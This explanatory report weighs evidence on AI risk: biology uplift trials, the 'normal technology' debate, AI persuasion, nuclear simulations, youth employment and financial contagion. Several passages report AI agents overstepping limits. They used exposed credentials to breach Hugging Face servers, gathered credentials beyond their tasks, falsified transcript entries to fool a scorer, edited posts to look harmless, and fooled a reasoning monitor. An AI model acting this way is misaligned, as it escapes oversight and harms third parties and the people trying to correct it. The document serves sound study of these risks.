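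The trial doesn't support much more than that. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, as a real attacker would. They were also novices, and two-fifths of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work.

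Specialists had expected a larger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts for the main measure were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Both forecasts were too high.

The forecasters would have been more accurate if the tasks had been done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also outscored experts with internet access on three of the four tests that had expert scores. About 90 per cent of the participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information out of the models despite the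 safeguards.

Together, the two studies suggest that AI had largely removed the shortage of knowledge but not of practical skill. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach things that written advice does not.

That barrier could fall with better models, or with equipment that does the handling. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The current estimate covers systems more than a year old and the people least able to use them. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, calls for a new trial about every six months and for pilot studies of how much AI helps people who are already experts. It also notes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the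 effect outside the laboratory.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will become an independent source of catastrophe, a position they set out in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Of the three views the Federation of American Scientists described, theirs is the one that compares AI with electricity. They deny that AI will behave like a new species with its own interests.

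Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests largely on a distinction between capability and power. However well a system plans, it can change the world only through the money, machines and permissions it controls. Organisations hand these over slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm, because they want proof of reliability first. They would not give important tasks to a system that had misbehaved on minor ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control a system without perfecting its goals, by limiting its access, monitoring and auditing it, and building in automatic cut-offs, as engineers already do with other hazardous machinery.

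The summer's incidents support the part about control. OpenAI found that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic concluded that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. Neither company used these protections in the tests. On this reading, the incidents were ordinary engineering failures, which engineers can fix.

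They are harder to reconcile with the claim that organisations decide how much power a system gets. Nobody gave the agents access to Hugging Face, but they found and used credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against this, because the agents were still in a laboratory and had not reached any customer. AISI similarly concludes that capable agents in internal research can cause harm, as can people who misuse public models.

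A defender could correctly answer that a few dozen servers are a long way from power over society, and Hugging Face shut the agents out within about two days. But the argument now depends on people taking power back quickly enough, rather than withholding it until a system has earned their trust.

Those who expect autonomous systems see the same events as the start of something larger. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The strongest support for this view in OpenAI's account is that some agents stopped working on their own problems and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This behavior is to be expected if Carlsmith's argument is right, because such resources help with almost any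 objective.

Anthropic's finding that its models never pursued a goal beyond the assigned exercise is less reassuring than it sounds. The objective in Carlsmith's argument can be an ordinary one that the system pursues without regard for limits, as the models did with a test score. The argument also requires that the pursuit grow until people can no longer reverse it, which did not happen in any of the incidents.

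So far, the evidence supports Carlsmith's claim that AI systems will take access nobody gave them, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can contain the result. A catastrophe would require both that systems take such access and that people fail to contain the result.

### Why the answer could change

Containment depends on how fast a system spreads and how quickly people notice. Suppose an out-of-control system starts on one computer and doubles the number it occupies every day. After eight days, about the time between the first intrusion into Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's own alert, it would occupy 256 computers. A more capable successor that doubled every twelve hours would occupy 65,536 in the same time. These growth rates are hypothetical, and the July breach did not grow like this. But if later systems spread faster, a response time that was good enough in 2026 may be too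 slow, even if the staff responsible are no less competent.

Shutting down a model may also become harder. In all the incidents, the models ran on computers that their developer or tester controlled. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable skill soon. If a downloaded model misbehaves, its developer can't switch it off, and whoever is running it may not want to.

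In an August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The change is small, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rating, though that interest would normally favor a lower one.

Defenders of the normal technology view should change their minds if an agent keeps running after its operators try to stop it, or copies itself to computers they don't control. Attacks like those of July would also be stronger evidence against their view if they happened in everyday use, with the usual protections on. Another bad sign would be agents deceiving human supervisors, because most forms of control depend on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.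 The falsifications were small, and when agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automatic scorer. AISI saw behaviour closer to deceiving supervisors when people challenged the malicious code in public and the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

If monitoring failed against more capable models, that would also count against the view. In one early example from Anthropic, a monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

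People who expect autonomous systems to cause a catastrophe should lower their estimates of that risk if unauthorised behaviour becomes rarer as models become more capable. There is some sign of this in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, where Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real targets. A fall that persisted in independent tests, with realistic settings and no hints that they were simulated, would be better evidence.

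The most informative trial result on weapons would be that people with AI completed a task nobody in the comparison group could. That would show AI giving people a new ability instead of only raising their chance of success. If a larger trial with current models and more experienced participants still found no clear advantage, that would be good evidence that practical skill remains a barrier.

The passage of time without a disaster is weak evidence for either side. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without one would still be about 90 per cent:

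0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Someone who believed the annual risk was zero and someone who believed it was 1 per cent would both expect a decade without a catastrophe. They would learn more from near misses, provided that companies and testing institutes keep disclosing them.

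## Whether AI measurably worsens misinformation, conflict and inequality

Misinformation, war and inequality come up in almost every argument that AI multiplies existing dangers, and researchers had data on parts of each before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An estimate of the multiplier m for any of them depends on how bad the problem already was, how much AI worsens it, whether that effect appears outside experiments, and how much AI also helps reduce it.

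### Misinformation

Campaigns, companies and governments were spending heavily on political persuasion long before chatbots, but individual messages have modest effects because people have settled opinions and limited attention. A conversation with a skilled advocate does more, but advocates don't have time to talk to every voter, a limit that AI removes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that tested whether AI is also more persuasive than skilled people in conversation.

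In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political instead. The effect of persuasion is the difference in final ratings between people who talked with a persuader and the control group.

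The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
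| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about a point, which could have been chance.

AI's advantage came mainly from volume. The AI systems sent about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, it did only as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

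The experiments measured persuasion in general, much of which does not involve misinformation. They bear on misinformation because false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, so someone who wanted to deceive voters would lose little persuasive power by doing so. Participants could also barely tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with participants' suspicion that the other side had lied (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

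However, the effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model raised the average donation by about 21p and the fundraisers by about 7p. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

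Dividing the immediate effects gives a multiplier for one conversation:

12.9 ÷ 7.3 ≈ 1.8

The multiplier for misinformation as a whole depends on two other quantities as well:

misinformation ≈ number of conversations × share that mislead × effect of each

AI could increase the number of conversations far more than the effect of each one, because an extra conversation costs almost nothing. The share of conversations that mislead people depends on who deploys the system and why. In the experiments, some AI models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, and others made far less accurate ones.

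Studies of real elections up to early 2025 found little effect of AI on the results. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections that *WIRED* catalogued in 2024. About half were not meant to deceive. For the rest, they judged that people could have made equally misleading material cheaply without AI, which would put m for election fakes close to 1.

A rough calculation shows how a large effect in an experiment can become a small one in an election. Suppose that one voter in twenty has a persuasive political conversation with an AI system ten months before polling day. The average opinion across the electorate would then move by about a tenth of a point on the 100-point scale:

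0.05 × 1.9 ≈ 0.1

If the same conversations happened just before people voted, the average would move by about 0.65 points, which might matter in a close race. But changing an opinion on a policy isn't the same as changing a vote, and rival campaigns would use the same tools. The larger obstacle is getting one voter in twenty to spend 15 minutes on such a conversation without payment.

Election studies from that period are a weaker guide to elections now. Narayanan and Kapoor's cases were mainly faked images, recordings and videos, which voters see or hear briefly and can't reply to. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations have since begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. No campaign has to start those conversations,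 which removes part of the obstacle.

AI can also reduce false beliefs. The psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that after people discussed a conspiracy theory they endorsed with GPT-4 Turbo, their belief in it fell by about a fifth, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Other researchers, whom Hackenburg and colleagues cite, have used chatbots to persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. The net effect therefore depends on how many conversations of each kind take place. Propagandists have a motive to pay for conversations that mislead, and the health agencies, charities and election officials who would pay for corrective ones often have less money. However, the chatbots people choose to consult are commercial products, whose makers usually want the answers to be right.

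### Conflict

AI's effect on war cannot be tested in experiments like those on persuasion, because researchers cannot randomly assign AI advisers to governments. For nuclear war, the closest thing to a baseline is the record before modern AI. The Lancet Commission counted 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, about one every three years, none of which ended in a nuclear exchange.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until it had made its own. The actions ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear launch.

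The models bluffed and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. They often met threats with escalation, and no model ever gave way or withdrew, even when losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks happened, but rarely. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, reports that models "reached for the nuclear trigger" in 95 per cent of simulations, which would be 20 games out of 21. Since all-out attacks were rare, that figure must include lesser steps, such as nuclear threats or the use of smaller weapons.

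The 95 per cent figure doesn't measure how much AI adds to the risk of war. No people played Payne's game, so there is no human rate to compare it with. The rules may also have encouraged escalation, because twelve of the games had a deadline and the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents and unauthorised acts. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models that had no deadline but won three-quarters of those with one. One model was passive in open-ended games but willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when time was running out and it faced defeat. Because escalation depended so much on the scenario, the rate can't be applied to a real crisis.

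In a 2024 experiment, which Payne summarises, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Because it compares models with people, this experiment is better evidence for a multiplier, though it concerns older models and a single crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of situations, testing models on the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control as well as escalation.

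None of this affects the risk of war unless governments let language models influence decisions about war. AI Frontiers argues that they won't delegate a nuclear launch to AI, because an enemy could feed a model false data and there is no data from a nuclear war to train one on. An American law calls for a human in the loop, and in late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. Leaders also don't want to give up the most important decision they could ever make. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone makes that decision. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

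These are good reasons to doubt that a machine will ever hold launch authority, but they are less convincing as reasons to doubt that AI advice could influence a leader's decision. The commentary assumes that a leader would have to consult an AI system knowingly and then follow it against his own judgement. But he forms that judgement from warning reports and intelligence summaries, which officers may have prepared with AI without telling him.

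Most of the commentary concerns a different danger, that AI makes people more likely to choose war. The argument begins with arms racing. In earlier races, the weaker side could stay far behind and still be safe. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 capital ships to Britain's 29, and Britain still had to take the German navy seriously. China deters the United States today with roughly 600 warheads against 3,700. Leaders describe AI as a contest in which second place is worthless and a lead may be permanent, so every advance by a rival looks like an emergency. The evidence for this is mostly what leaders say, and they also talk this way to win budgets.

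AI can also cause governments to misjudge one another. Leaders of the United States and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, have already reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online. Governments also cannot count a rival's AI capability the way they once counted ships or missiles. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead, first in bombers and then in missiles. According to AI Frontiers, both beliefs contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Before 1914, railways and fast-firing artillery were believed to favour whoever attacked first, but they turned out to favour the defence. AI Frontiers argues that there is a similar belief about AI today.

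The remaining mechanism is speed. Governments have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to confirm that missiles are coming and decide what to do. Boost-glide weapons, which ride a rocket to high altitude and then glide and manoeuvre towards the target, can cut this to less than ten minutes because sensors detect them later. People deciding under such pressure tend to settle on the first idea proposed, and several of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in its first days. AI Frontiers attributes the problem to AI because these weapons use it to steer. But Russia put its Avangard glider into service in 2019, years before the current generation of AI, so AI probably accounts for only a small part of the problem.

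The three mechanisms act on different parts of the risk:

yearly risk of nuclear war = crises per year × chance that a crisis turns nuclear

Arms racing would raise the number of crises, while misjudgement and haste would make each one more dangerous. In an invented example, two crises a decade, each with a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, would give a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent. If AI raised both the number of crises and the chance of war in each by a quarter, the yearly risk would be about 0.31 per cent, and m would be nearly 1.6. Yet the chance of a decade without nuclear war would fall only from 98 to 97 per cent. Even a large multiplier would therefore be undetectable in the historical record, and researchers have to look for it in the steps that lead to war, such as how often leaders act on faked information.

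The use of AI in conventional war is well documented. According to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, and Israel struck thousands more. Both used AI to track hundreds of thousands of moving objects and assign targets. Iran used it to track tankers and American helicopters. One military analysis described the cycle of hiding, firing, finding and striking as a "90-second war" that went on for months. The AI Frontiers commentary finds no link between AI and the decision to start the war.

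The number of strikes doesn't give a value for m either, because one would need to know how many targets the same forces would have hit without AI and what happened to the people nearby. AI targeting could kill more people by making more strikes possible, or fewer by identifying the right building more accurately. AI could have other benefits that are as hard to measure as its dangers. It could make nuclear crises safer, for example if better analysis of sensor data helped a duty officer recognise a false alarm. Payne thinks simulations like his own might also help strategists understand how a crisis escalates, provided that someone has checked the models against human behaviour.

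### Inequality

Economists have much better data on inequality, but recent AI studies mostly cover whether young people in rich countries can get a first professional job. KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures that put unemployment in June 2026 at 5.7 per cent for recent American graduates and 4.1 per cent for all workers. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared, which is too early for AI to have started it.

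The best-known evidence that AI has made things worse comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. They used monthly payroll records from ADP, an American payroll company, for between 3.5 and 5 million workers. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do, then followed employment from November 2022 to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives their main result:

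0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. The same calculation gave 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The losses are in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work.

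This is a substantial effect outside the laboratory, if AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. They call their results descriptive, and they tested how much of the gap other differences between occupations could explain. The table compares the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
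|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| How much of the work people do from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| Both of these, and sensitivity to interest rates | −8.0 |

The true gap could be anywhere from about 19 points to zero. Adjusting for education changes the estimate most, but the reason is unclear. Demand for young people in graduate occupations may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge that a degree provides, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect being studied. The researchers also acknowledge that exposed and unexposed occupations diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

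The main rival explanation is remote work. New employees learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, who can see when something is going wrong. When those colleagues work from home, beginners are harder to supervise and take longer to become useful, so a firm has more reason to hire someone who already knows the job. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined this using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025.

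Jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with. Financial analysts rank high on both measures and carpenters rank low on both. When Lambert and Schindler considered AI exposure alone, an increase of two standard deviations predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. The same increase on their remote-work scale, roughly the distance from carpenters to financial analysts, predicted about the same fall when considered alone. When they entered both in one model, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a size they couldn't distinguish from zero. Firms that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

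Other research supports the same conclusion. Fortune (2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists traced the whole relative rise in youth unemployment to fields where people can work remotely. Temple University (2026) reports that its economist Joshua Mask found no consistent harm to new workers in occupations exposed to AI.

Remote work can't account for everything in the payroll data. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for it using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap narrowed only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Remote work also doesn't readily explain why young people lost ground specifically in occupations where AI does tasks outright. Much of the disagreement between the two teams may come from what they measured. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted how many young people had jobs up to the middle of 2026, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires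 in four countries up to 2025. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out a strong effect of AI on the labour market.

The two explanations may also be linked. Forked Lightning argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs into routine tasks that people could send and receive online, which prepared those tasks for AI. If so, some of the decline has both causes, and no statistical model can attribute it entirely to one.

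*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used official survey data for June, July and August 2026 to test whether AI was shutting graduates out of work altogether, an effect that should be visible when a new class leaves university. According to a Greek news report on the study, unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3 per cent over those months, higher than a year earlier but within the normal range. It did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between unemployment in 2026 and the availability of remote work.

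This result is compatible with the payroll data. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't change, although her prospects are worse. National surveys also include few people in any narrow group, so they could miss a moderate effect. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that unemployment rose 0.55 percentage points among graduates of all ages in more exposed occupations. In that study, the fall in employment was among young workers without a degree. Over a third of workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations have no bachelor's degree, and many of them work in office and administrative jobs. This may matter more for inequality than the difficulties of new graduates, since people without degrees usually earn less already.

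AI's effect on whole economies still looks small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes national studies in Denmark and the United States that found no clear relation between AI and total employment. The losses it reports are in particular trades. Four months after ChatGPT's release, for instance, writers on one freelance platform were earning 5.2 per cent less a month.

AI also narrows some gaps between workers. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a large field study in which customer-support staff used an AI assistant. Productivity rose much more among novices and less skilled workers than among experienced ones, apparently because the assistant passed on the methods of the best staff.

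Both effects can occur in the same firm. For example, a firm might employ ten juniors on £25,000 and ten seniors on £50,000. AI makes the juniors more productive, so the firm raises their pay to £30,000 but employs only eight of them. Among people with jobs, seniors now earn 1.67 times as much as juniors, down from 2 times. If the two who lost their jobs are included with no income, the average junior gets £24,000 and the ratio rises to 2.08. Whether AI appears to reduce or increase inequality in this firm therefore depends on whether a study measures only wages or also counts lost jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have so far adjusted the number of young people they employ rather than their base pay.

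There is less evidence on whether AI widens gaps between countries, because the studies above cover only rich ones. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that people in Singapore used its Claude models more than four times as much as the country's share of the world's working-age population would predict, and people in Nigeria about a fifth as much. These figures cover one company's products and measure use, not income. Poor countries could fall behind if the productivity gains and the profits both go to rich ones. They could also catch up if the customer-support result holds more widely, because a rural clinic with no specialist has more to gain from a competent assistant than a teaching hospital does. Neither effect has a measured size that could be included in m.

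### Where the case for a multiplier is strongest

The evidence is strongest for inequality, in the narrow sense of young people's access to jobs that AI can partly do. Ordinary employment data show a large gap that has kept widening and is concentrated where one would expect if AI were replacing people. Estimates that allow for other differences between occupations are compatible with AI having caused anything from none of the gap to nearly all of it. For inequality in income or wealth as a whole, or between countries, it is not yet known whether m is above 1, because the gains to novices may offset some of the losses.

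Misinformation comes a fairly close second. The causal evidence is better than for inequality, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to AI or human persuaders, and 1.8 is a sound estimate for one conversation immediately after it ends. Misinformation ranks lower because AI had no visible effect on election results up to early 2025, and there is evidence that it can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. No value of m is defensible for misinformation across a society, because estimating it would require knowing how many persuasive conversations people have with AI and how many of those mislead them.

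Conflict ranks last, and no part of it has a usable number. The simulations show how models behave when they run imaginary countries, a role no government has proposed giving them. The argument about human choices is supported by sensible mechanisms and suggestive history, but nobody has measured AI's effects on arms races, misjudgement or decision time. The danger may still be large, since a modest multiplier on the risk of nuclear war could do more harm than a large one on youth unemployment.

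New evidence could change this ranking fairly quickly. Misinformation could move to first place if a campaign let researchers offer AI conversations in randomly chosen districts and compare the votes there with those in other districts. For inequality, the most useful data would come from firms where junior staff work in the office every day. If those firms have also cut junior hiring since adopting AI, remote work is unlikely to explain the cuts.

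## Whether AI tightens the links between crises

If AI is an accelerant (c above 1 in the formula R = h + m·P + c·J), it should make trouble spread from one system to another more often, faster or more strongly. Bales and Kasirzadeh explain how AI could weaken a society's defences, but they don't measure how trouble spreads. Financial regulators come closest to measuring it. They have good evidence that AI is adding connections between markets, but much less evidence that crises have spread through those connections.

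### Why simultaneous crises are weak evidence

Several crises can worsen at once without affecting one another. Suppose an energy crisis and a financial crisis each happen in one year out of four, independently, so that they coincide in one year out of sixteen. If AI made each of them twice as common, still independently, they would coincide in one year out of four, which is four times as often. AI would be acting as a multiplier, since neither crisis would have caused the other.

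A better measure compares the chance of the second crisis with and without the first, as Ord's Δ does for existential catastrophe:

L = Pr(B | A) − Pr(B | not A)

A is the energy crisis and B is the financial crisis. In the example, both probabilities rise from 25 to 50 per cent, so L is zero before and after the rise. An accelerant would make L larger.

L can still be misleading if something else causes both crises. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports that the war in the Middle East sharply raised energy prices and government bond yields. The committee expected the same shock to put pressure on share prices and private credit. An analyst who saw all these markets deteriorate during an AI boom might blame AI for a pattern that the war could explain.

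### Shared models and providers in finance

Finance is the easiest place to look for tighter links, because markets record prices continuously and regulators already survey firms about AI. One worry is homogeneity, with many banks and funds relying on the same few models. Suppose 100 funds each misjudge how much to sell, typically by £10 million in one direction or the other. If their errors are unrelated, most of them cancel out. If the errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), the typical error in total sales is

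£10 million × √(100 + 100 × 99 × ρ)

This comes to £100 million when ρ is zero, about £456 million when it is 0.2 and £1 billion when it is 1. A modest correlation between the funds' errors therefore makes their joint error more than four times as large, even though no fund has become less accurate.

British firms increasingly use the same suppliers. The figures below come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary of the next survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority.

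| Survey result | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that come from outside suppliers | about 33% | 39% |
| Share of cloud relationships held by the top three providers | 73% | 79% |
| Share of model relationships held by the top three providers | 44% | 54% |

The rise may be partly an artefact of the surveys. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the questions changed between surveys, and that the results describe only the firms that took part. The provider shares also count all relationships equally, so a bank that uses a model to summarise meetings counts as much as one that uses it to price loans. Still, outside suppliers provide 53 per cent of the systems that firms consider most important, and only a minority of firms have tested a plan for leaving a cloud provider.

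AI agents all selling at once is mostly a future risk. Lewis Silkin reports that 80 per cent of survey respondents had deployed agents, but only 2 per cent gave them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments. However, older forms of machine learning already help to run high-frequency trading, so AI could be causing some correlated selling that no one has traced to it.

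Few supervisors would notice if AI made markets move together. In the survey behind the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), 28 authorities described how they monitor AI, and only a few collected data on this. The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, also found that firms appeared to make little use of generative AI in critical functions. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) summarises twelve practices that the Board proposed in June 2026, covering AI governance, development and deployment. These practices are useful for individual firms, but a well-governed fund can still sell at the same time as its rivals.

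Some direct evidence on speed comes from financial markets. *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions* (Collins, 2026) notes that a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon caused a dip in American share prices in 2023. It also cites a study in which AI-generated content, interacting with automated trading, moved individual shares by 3 to 7 per cent before people could check it. But the dip soon passed, the movements in the study were in single shares, and neither example shows the trouble spreading to another system.

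Failures at a common supplier have caused interruptions. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services led the Bank to conclude that financial firms should avoid depending on a single provider of critical software. These outages are evidence about cloud computing in general, because a failed data centre also stops software without AI, and banks were moving that software to the cloud before ChatGPT existed.

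### How AI borrowing connects markets

The financing of AI creates another set of links, which don't depend on banks using AI themselves. Some of the largest deals are circular. A chipmaker, for example, might buy a stake in an AI developer, which in return promises to buy its chips. If the developer gets into trouble, the chipmaker loses both the value of its stake and the sales it expected. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes a review by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) of 14 such deals since 2023. Investors had put in about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promises of future revenue.

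Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, have also begun to borrow heavily from ordinary bond investors. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) puts this at about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The IMF puts the hyperscalers' share at 10 per cent, up from less than 1 per cent in 2024, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. By either figure, an investor who bought a broad bond fund two years ago to avoid technology shares now has a noticeable stake in AI.

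According to Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish news report, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, thought in October 2025 that an AI crash would not necessarily spread to the financial system because equity rather than debt was funding most of the boom. But since 2024, hedge funds' equity positions and borrowing against shares have grown from 10 to about 15 per cent of the advanced economies' output.

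In July 2026 a hedge fund called Situational Awareness lost money on concentrated AI investments that it had bought with borrowed money. Its lenders demanded more collateral, which forced it to sell, and such sales can lower prices for other investors. In the autumn, worries about AI companies brought major share indices down by 4 to 6 per cent over three months, according to Reuters' shorter version of Milliken and Seers's article. World Journal's Chinese-language report *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* says companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value in one November week, though prices later partly recovered. Hedge funds that were reducing their debts made the swings larger.

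A fall in an index doesn't show that trouble has spread beyond AI. Seven large technology companies make up over 30 per cent of the S&P 500, the main American index. If they all fell by 20 per cent and every other share stayed where it was, the index would still fall by 6 per cent:

0.30 × 20% = 6%

Evidence of tighter links has to come from markets that AI companies do not dominate. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, is the most useful assessment here because it distinguishes amplification within markets from spillovers between them. The Bank found that existing weaknesses had amplified some price movements, but that spillovers had been limited. For instance, when hedge-fund sales pushed up the yield on French government bonds, British government bonds were little affected.

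The same document contains the strongest official warning. Because AI financing has grown so fast and become so complex and circular, the Bank thinks it "increasingly likely for stress in one area to propagate to another". This is close to a direct claim that c is rising, but it is a judgement about the structure of the financing, and the limited spillovers so far neither support nor refute it. Investors can absorb a moderate loss on AI shares, but after a severe one they might have to sell government bonds to repay their lenders.

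Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that some private credit funds have become more selective about lending to data centres, a small sign that stress is already spreading. The Bank warns that trouble at one firm can affect the terms for similar projects. This caution could also limit a later crash, because the funds would hold fewer bad loans.

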